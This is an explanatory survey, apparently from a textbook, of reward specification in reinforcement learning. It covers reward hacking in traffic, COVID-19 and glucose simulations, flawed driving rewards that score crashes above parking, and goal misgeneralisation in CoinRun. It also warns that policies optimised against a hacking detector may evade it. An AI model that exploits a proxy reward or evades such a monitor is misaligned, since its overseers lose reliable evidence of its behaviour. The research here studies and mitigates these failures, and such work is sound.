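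Abel and colleagues also estimated how often tasks fail in this way. In small worlds, typically with four situations and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random, the results are of little use for estimating how often real tasks fail, but they show that failures also occur outside specially built examples.

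Abel and colleagues developed algorithms that can efficiently find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, given a complete description of the task and of a finite environment. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know which house the robot will clean may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if each house has one.

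### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

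- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee that every history has a utility, u, and that the average utility ranks the gambles correctly. The reward for a step can then be the resulting change in utility. A single number per step is enough, but computing it may require the whole history.

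Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference, and it removes the need for that memory. If t is a first step and h is everything that follows, the utility must have the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. A first step can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse their order. The task with two tools breaks this rule, because vacuuming the study is the better continuation after mopping the hall but the worse one after vacuuming the hall.

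Under the theorem, preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they meet all five conditions. This guarantees that a suitable reward exists for such preferences, but the designer may not have found it. A proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the right reward can still form a hackable pair with it.

Bowling and colleagues defend the conditions as a description of rational goals. People often act inconsistently, but how they pursue a goal is separate from the goal itself.

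The strongest objection to the conditions is that some reasonable goals violate them. Suppose the owner wants the house as clean as possible, as long as the robot breaks no more than one object a week on average. Each week, plan A brings 5 points of cleanliness and one breakage, while plan B brings 8 points but two breakages, so the owner prefers A. Then suppose the owner tosses a coin each week and leaves the robot off if it lands tails. Plan A now averages 2.5 points and half a breakage, and B averages 4 points and one breakage. Both meet the limit, so the owner now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case and accept that their account doesn't cover such goals.

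"Safety first" breaks continuity because, if the owner would not accept any chance of fire in return for a cleaner house, no gamble between a clean house and a fire is exactly as good as a dirty house. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for such goals, which rank objectives by priority instead of trading them off. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out values that cannot be compared. Completeness allows someone to value justice and mercy equally, for example, but not to hold that the two cannot be compared.

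A later paper, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), argues that animals' drives often work as minimum requirements, which can violate independence and continuity just as the limit on breakages does. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes dropping the reward function altogether, mainly because even a perfectly specified reward may be too hard to optimise in a game as long and complex as Zelda.

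Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence, with the ranking of policies it produces as its meaning. They list several ways of writing goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including limits on average costs and logical rules about the order of events. Standard algorithms can easily work with Markov rewards, though, so a designer may have good practical reasons to use one even when another form would describe the task better.

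## The highway merge: higher reward and longer commutes

The theorem on hackable pairs does not show how often training reaches a policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained systems of increasing ability on rewards they had deliberately made slightly wrong, then judged the results by the true reward.

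In one simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars. A neural network sets the acceleration of the rest, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The goal is a short mean commute, but the network is trained on a proxy reward, the mean speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never let them merge. Highway traffic then flowed freely and the mean speed rose, but the mean commute also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

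Mean speed and mean commute time can rise together. In an invented example, twenty cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with two kilometres to go. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 20 metres a second and arrives after 100 seconds. If they stay parked, the highway cars drive at 25 metres a second and arrive after 80 seconds. The mean speed, counting the two parked cars as zero, rises from 20 to about 22.7 metres a second. But once the ramp cars have waited ten minutes, the mean commute has already risen from 100 to 127 seconds. A parked car's speed can't fall below zero, so it can lower the mean speed only by its share of the traffic, but the time it adds to the mean commute has no upper limit.

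### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used three simulations besides traffic. In the first, a policy decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing rules in response to COVID-19 in a simulated population. In the second, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The third is the Atari game River Raid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

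The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations but gives one too much or too little weight. A reward with an ontological flaw measures the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commute time. A reward with a scope flaw measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

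Pan and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. Depending on the simulation, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable numbers, called parameters, as the smallest.

| Simulation | Flaw | Proxy reward | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
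| Traffic | Weighting | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed near the merge only | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Weighting | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Weighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
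| River Raid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. At a certain network size, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a term from physics for sudden changes such as freezing. An engineer who audited only the smaller networks in the merge simulation would have seen cars merging properly and little sign of how the larger networks would behave.

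The researchers chose which flaws to test, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in general. The count also depends on what they varied, such as network size or training length. In River Raid, larger networks did not lower the true reward when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training with the same kind of flaw did lower it, after an early period in which both the proxy and true rewards rose.

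In two other experiments, the proxy reward barely changed while the true reward fell. One gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration. The other gave the COVID-19 policy more test results, and its true reward fell only slightly. Anyone comparing the policies within each experiment by proxy reward alone would have judged them about equally good.

### Where the rising proxy was informative

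In River Raid, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true reward, which was the game's own score. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Penalizing shooting looks like a poor choice, because the game awards points for destroying enemies. But the game also awards points for passing checkpoints, and the larger networks steered more skilfully and survived for longer.

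Even here, some networks earned a high proxy reward through a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. To catch this, an audit would only need to check whether the plane had moved.

The glucose simulation is harder to judge. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. By that calculation, treatment by a larger network still cost more overall.

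The rising proxy was therefore good evidence about health but misleading about cost. A doctor might well prefer the larger network. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, so that the patient's health was the true reward and cost was the proxy.

The COVID-19 result also depends on what the true reward includes. The larger network tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its policy counts as worse only because the true reward included the political damage from strict rules when few people seemed to be ill.

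### Why a positive correlation is not enough

Pan and colleagues checked whether such failures happen only when the proxy has little to do with the goal. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. For a given network size, they took one policy from the first 1% of training and the one that later reached the highest proxy reward. They ran each policy for 30 trajectories and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward.

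The correlation between the proxy and true rewards was positive in most settings, including some in which training on the proxy lowered the true reward. It was weaker after training but still high. It was negative only in the merge task that used speed in place of commute time. The correlation was somewhat informative, since the most strongly correlated pairs of rewards showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

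Proxy and true returns can be positively correlated even when hacking occurs, because the correlation compares attempts by one policy, while training replaces that policy with another. In an invented example, three attempts by a small network earn proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and true returns of 1, 2 and 3. Three attempts by a large network earn proxy returns of 6, 7 and 8 and true returns of −4, −3 and −2. The correlation is 1 within each network, but switching from the small network to the large one raises the average proxy return from 2 to 7 and lowers the average true return from 2 to −3.

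Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speed correlated with shorter commutes in the merge simulation, the opposite of Pan and colleagues' result. Laidlaw and colleagues measured single steps of human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues measured whole attempts by networks in training.

Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of ordinary traffic contain almost no evidence about what a high mean speed indicates when a car does. A designer who watches that traffic would reasonably conclude that speed is a good proxy, but if parking on the ramp earns more reward, training moves the policy towards the situations that the records leave out.

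### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave a detector one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably, and the detector scored other policies by how suspicious they were. One of the researchers had labelled those policies acceptable or problematic based on their true reward. The team excluded the ambiguous ones, which left 74 policies across five tasks.

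Each detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular steps, measured how far that policy's action probabilities were from the trusted policy's in the same situation. Two detectors averaged this distance over the attempt, each with a different distance formula. A third used the range, the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

Pan and colleagues graded the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ordering gives 100%. The COVID-19 task had 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs. One of the averaging detectors scored 45.2% on this task, equivalent to ordering 19 pairs correctly.

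Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range detector scored 88.1% on COVID-19 but only 57.1% on the merge with the flaw in scope. On the merge with speed in place of commute time, the averaging detectors scored 52.7% and 55.4%, and the range detector scored 71.4%. Small differences between these scores mean little with so few policies, but none of the detectors was reliable enough to replace an audit.

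Detection is difficult partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better. A detector may also stop working once engineers use it in training. Pan and colleagues warn that the policy would then be optimised against the detector as well, so it might learn bad behaviour that the detector misses.

### A definition based on old behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues also start from a known policy, such as human-like driving, which they call the base policy. They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation, r, with the true reward is positive over the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

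The first condition excludes rewards that never resembled the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy does not count as hacking. Unlike the definition of a hackable pair, this one applies only to the policy that optimisation produces, so reversals between other policies don't matter. Whether that policy counts as hacking therefore depends on the base policy, and a very poor base policy is easy to beat.

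They then proved how far a policy can depart from the base policy before a higher proxy reward stops guaranteeing a higher true reward. Let Δ be a policy's gain in average reward per step over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

Δ_true ≥ (1/r) · [Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two policies differ in how often they take each action in each situation. Each policy's visit counts are scaled to add up to 1, which gives a frequency for every pair of situation and action. For each step the new policy takes, we divide its frequency for that pair by the base policy's. χ² is the average of these ratios, minus 1.

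To prove the bound, let Z̃ and Z be the proxy and true rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. Under that policy, the mismatch Z̃ − rZ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that changing the visit counts can move the average mismatch by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

For example, suppose r is 0.6 and the base policy spends 1% of its steps parked on the ramp. If training raises that share to 2% and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.08 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. If training raises the share to 50%, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed 3.9 standard deviations to guarantee one. If the base policy never parks on the ramp, the bound doesn't apply to a policy that does. A rise in score that would be good evidence if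 the policy behaved much as before can therefore be almost worthless if its behavior has changed a lot.

### Training with a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues base their remedy on the bound, training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They can't calculate the visit frequencies directly in large simulations, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' steps apart and use it to estimate the ratio of those frequencies.

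Developers of language models already penalise departures from an earlier policy, but they usually compare action probabilities, as Pan and colleagues' detectors did. This can miss small changes in action that add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, while the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. Comparing visit counts reveals this because it includes the situations that the policy reaches.

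The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. The language-model task used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one in place of the true reward. Each answer in that task is a single action, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visit counts.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
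|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Every policy trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while every policy trained with the penalty did better. In traffic and glucose, the penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in COVID-19 they achieved only about 16%. Laidlaw and colleagues left the last cell empty because even the larger reward model could be hacked with enough optimisation.

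These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. In traffic, a quarter of that strength gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that nobody could choose the strength this way in practice, and that people can estimate the correlation r only roughly.

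Liu and colleagues also found that some of the penalised policies still reached situations that the base policy never had, because the second network had not trained for long enough to recognise them. Training it for longer greatly reduced the problem. Their own method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy. It achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and a comparable true reward, but somebody still has to choose r. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening the training updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong.

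### Repairing the reward

A penalty leaves the flawed reward in place and limits how far the policy can exploit it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way to correct the reward itself. The method trains a policy on the proxy and pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to the proxy from judgements of which attempt in each pair is better, and repeats the process with the corrected reward. In the traffic task, each round used 19 attempts from each policy, giving 361 pairs. The COVID-19 task used 6,241 pairs a round.

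If the proxy ranks two attempts wrongly, the correction could raise the reward for the better attempt or lower it for the worse one. The method favours lowering the reward for the worse one. In a small test world where a robot waters tomatoes, a version without this preference gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did, and the robot stopped exploring better options.

The corrected rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in traffic, COVID-19, glucose and the tomato world. At the numbers of comparisons tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, although its advantage in traffic was not clear. The comparisons provide evidence about behaviour that the original score did not. In these experiments, however, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, and human judges might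 be less consistent.

The researchers also trained policies on the corrected rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held up or improved in traffic and COVID-19, but in glucose it eventually got worse.

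## Driving rewards: checking a reward function before training on it

Pan and colleagues learned what their flawed rewards led to by training networks on them. Some flaws can be found before training, because a reward function is a formula that anyone can apply to an imagined trajectory. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 published papers that used reinforcement learning and studied ten in detail, usually writing to the researchers for information that the papers left out. They could work out the reward for a crash in nine of the ten. In the tenth, the simulated cars apparently couldn't crash.

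### A crash that outscores a parked car

The method starts with two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car stays parked. They computed the return of each. If the trajectory with the crash has the higher return, the reward function ranks at least that pair incorrectly.

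One of the nine rewards comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car moves fully into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 points if a collision destroys the car. On a route of one kilometre at 60 km/h, the returns are:

- Crash halfway, after leaving the lane: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
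- Stay parked: 0
- Reach the destination: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The crash beats the parked car by 501 points. Destroying the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score than the parked car, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Typically, the car earns points for speed or distance at every step but loses points for a collision only once. In another of the seven, the car earns about 612 points before it crashes and then loses 11.

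The average return under such a reward is poor evidence of safety. With the CARLA reward, a policy that reaches the destination on half its drives and crashes halfway through the rest averages 752 points, while a policy that always stops safely after three quarters of the route gets 750.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The other two rewards ranked the crash below the parked car, but that is a low standard. All driving carries some risk, so a reward must also set how much risk is acceptable. Under the continuity condition from utility theory, some gamble between a successful drive and a crash is exactly as good as staying parked, which gives a way to measure the acceptable risk.

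Suppose a successful drive returns 10, parking returns 0 and a crash returns −50. If the car succeeds with probability p, the expected return from driving is

10p − 50(1 − p)

This equals 0, the return from parking, when p = 5/6, the indifference point. Above that probability, the reward ranks driving over parking. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use the same returns for a car that crashes on one drive in ten. Its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's, although most people would rather stay at home.

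Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into a distance. At p = 5/6 there are five successful drives for each crash, and the crash itself happens halfway along the route. For a route of length L,

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

On a 10 km route, the break-even distance between crashes is (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km, so the reward would favour driving over parking for any policy that crashes less often than that.

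One of the two remaining rewards was for crossing an intersection. Its returns were −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying still until time ran out and 0.8 for success, so the indifference point was a 0.835 chance of success. At that point, the car would crash about once in six attempts, or once every 0.11 km. For the other reward, which was for driving through a crowd, the indifference point was one crash in 26 attempts, or one every 1.02 km.

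For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about once every 2,000 km. They took the risk of a police-reported crash in that age group and multiplied it by 37 to account for alcohol. A policy could crash 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

The comparison in kilometres is rough because the two routes were 20 and 40 metres long and covered difficult places, and because police reports miss many minor collisions. But one crash in 26 attempts would be unacceptable however long the route.

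### Why designers keep the penalty small

Requiring 2,000 km per crash on the 10 km route would take a crash return of about −1,995 instead of −50. One objection is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, so with such a large penalty it would learn to stay parked before it learned to drive, while a mild penalty lets it gather experience.

Knox and colleagues reply that no single mild penalty works throughout training. As the policy improves and crashes less often, the same penalty discourages crashes less, so it would have to grow. They argue that the task's reward shouldn't depend on how good the current policy is. Instead, the designer can set the full penalty in the true reward and start with a policy that already drives fairly well. Or training can start with a smaller penalty as temporary shaping and gradually raise it to the full value, so that by the end the policy is learning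 from the true reward alone.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it; they list it as future work. Choosing the full penalty is also hard. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

Training settings can also undo a large penalty. Some programs clip rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving. Discounting similarly shrinks rewards and penalties for distant events. Knox calculates that with ten steps a second and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 69 seconds ahead keeps 0.1% of its value. One of the ten driving papers used a γ of 0.9, which reduces the penalty for a crash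 4.4 seconds ahead to 1% of its value. The returns in the review are undiscounted, so they describe the task as the reward function defines it and not exactly what the algorithms maximised.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including the comparison of trajectories and the indifference point. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning that there may be one.

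| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Clear shaping in 13 of 19, none with a stated guarantee among the 8 studied in detail |
| Order of trajectories | A worse trajectory earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows too many crashes | 9 of 9 |
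| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy earns more by behaving badly | No blatant cases |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until training went well | All 8 whose researchers described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

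The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight or overtake. Such behaviour usually accompanies good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Legitimate parts of a reward can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that fuel use and collisions are both outcomes people care about. If their weights are right, a policy can gain reward by trading one for the other only when the overall result is better. Lane position is a hint about how to drive, so a policy can gain reward for it while the overall result gets worse. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem.

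Heading alignment and steering smoothness are still among the commonly used rewards, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

### Tuning by trial and error

In trial-and-error design, a researcher writes a reward, trains a policy on it, watches the result and adjusts the reward until the policy behaves well. Knox and colleagues think this use of behavioural evidence may explain why they found no blatant loopholes. But the evidence comes from one algorithm and one length of training, and they suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer, when new faults can appear. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when a policy's behaviour changes the designer's view of what the task should be.

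Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends without hunger. A designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

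In one-hour sessions, thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under that reward did worse than the best policy under the true measure in at least some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners.

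One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to drink forever, because the agent can keep collecting 0.3 by staying at the water. Small repeated rewards add up, as in CoastRunners, even though each number looks reasonable as a rating of its situation. About 83% of the participants rated situations one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned that the rewards would accumulate.

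Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. A reward counted as overfitted if a reward the participant had discarded produced at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin is 2% of the possible million steps, so the 68% includes mild cases. Some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

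In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. In this grid world, a reward's success with one discount factor was almost no evidence that it would work with the other. The researchers tested only this domain, and results may differ on larger tasks.

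### Scoring agreement with people

Instead of adjusting a reward until one policy behaves well, a designer can adjust it until it ranks outcomes as people do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and a program compares the same pairs by their expected returns. The score is

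σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The earlier returns were 10 for a successful drive, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one drive in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it below the successful drive but above the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car above it. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, giving a score of (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or about 0.67.

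Lowering the crash return to −90 brings the gamble's expected return to 0, the same as parking. P is then 5, Q is 0 and X₀ is 1, so the score rises to 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. At −100, the gamble falls below parking and the score reaches 1. This perfect score means only that the reward ranks these four options correctly. On a 10 km route, the same reward would still favour driving over parking as long as the car crashed less than once every 105 km.

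Computing the coefficient doesn't require knowing the true reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, provided that the trajectories in each pair begin in the same situation or with the same mix of starting situations.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. However, they were choosing between finished reward functions, and the "expert" ranking they relied on came from the true measure, so it contained no human error.

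Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft on a pad. This time a person had judged 148 pairs of video clips. All the participants saw the returns for each pair, but only six saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

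Tuning was still slow, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient, which an algorithm can maximise directly to learn the weights from the judged pairs. Policies trained on these learned rewards landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for a standard method of learning from the same comparisons. That difference was not statistically significant. Policies trained on the simulation's original reward landed on the pad in 100% of attempts.

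In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, the team gave the new method 1,429 comparisons that favoured shorter lap times. The resulting policies averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 276 seconds for policies trained on the original reward.

### Trajectories nobody wrote down

These methods test a reward only on the trajectories that somebody supplies. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) warn that a narrow selection can hide faults that appear on other trajectories, and recommend including very different behaviours. In Hungry Thirsty, which takes place on a 4 × 4 grid, scores from 12 varied trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200. A city street has far more possible situations, so a dozen trajectories would cover much less of it.

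Checking one more trajectory can change the verdict on even the most cautious reward function in the review, which is for driving through a crowd. It subtracts 1 point for each second of driving or waiting. A collision subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in metres per second, so a car that hits someone at a crawl loses little more than 500 points. The calculation for the parked car stopped at the 120-second time limit, when the car had lost 120 points by waiting. Without that limit, a car that waited ten minutes for people to clear the road would lose at least 600 points and score lower than one that slowly drove into a pedestrian.

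Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem with a stationary obstacle. If penalties for lack of progress keep accumulating, crashing can bring a smaller total penalty than waiting. They also note that a car rewarded for speed or distance travelled gets that reward even when it drives away from its destination. They call for a systematic way to validate rewards.

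The check for a wrong order needs pairs that everyone ranks the same way, so even a careful list leaves out comparisons on which people disagree. Passengers, pedestrians and a taxi company, for example, may want different trade-offs between speed and comfort. Knox and colleagues give an example that seems easier. One car always stops halfway to its destination, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before starting. A reward for the fraction of the route completed treats the two equally. They would prefer the second car for their own commutes, but they note that the value of being dropped off early depends on where the passenger is and why they are travelling.

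A computer can search for some of the missing trajectories. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a method in which designers state rules for the reward, for example that no part of it should increase once the car is in an unsafe situation. A program then explores a simplified model of the car and its reward, and returns a counterexample if it finds a sequence of events that breaks a rule. Designers can then correct the reward before training. The search can find trajectories that the designers didn't imagine, but only if those trajectories break a stated rule and can occur in the simplified model.

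## The coin game: the right reward and the wrong goal

A high return can mislead even when the reward function is correct. The reward in CoinRun, a simple platform game, is hard to fault. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

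Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin. With so many levels, the agents could not rely on memorised moves, and they learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in a random place the agents could still reach. The agents continued to avoid enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They did this consistently across ten training runs with different random starting points.

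This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that their definition does not require a system to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

Langosco and colleagues show their failure rates only in a graph, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported numbers in *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more often than a crude program that just moved or jumped to the right, which got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They scored attempts differently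 from Langosco and colleagues, so their percentages do not match the graph.

### Two goals with the same return

In the training levels, an agent that reaches the end also gets the coin. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" therefore earn the same return on every level:

J_coin(π) = J_end(π) for every policy π

A high training return is equally probable under either goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the return is no evidence of which goal the agent learned, however many levels it completes. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

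The goal the agent learns then depends on what its network and training algorithm pick up most easily. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows this without involving position. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported the same preference for colour in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, where an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

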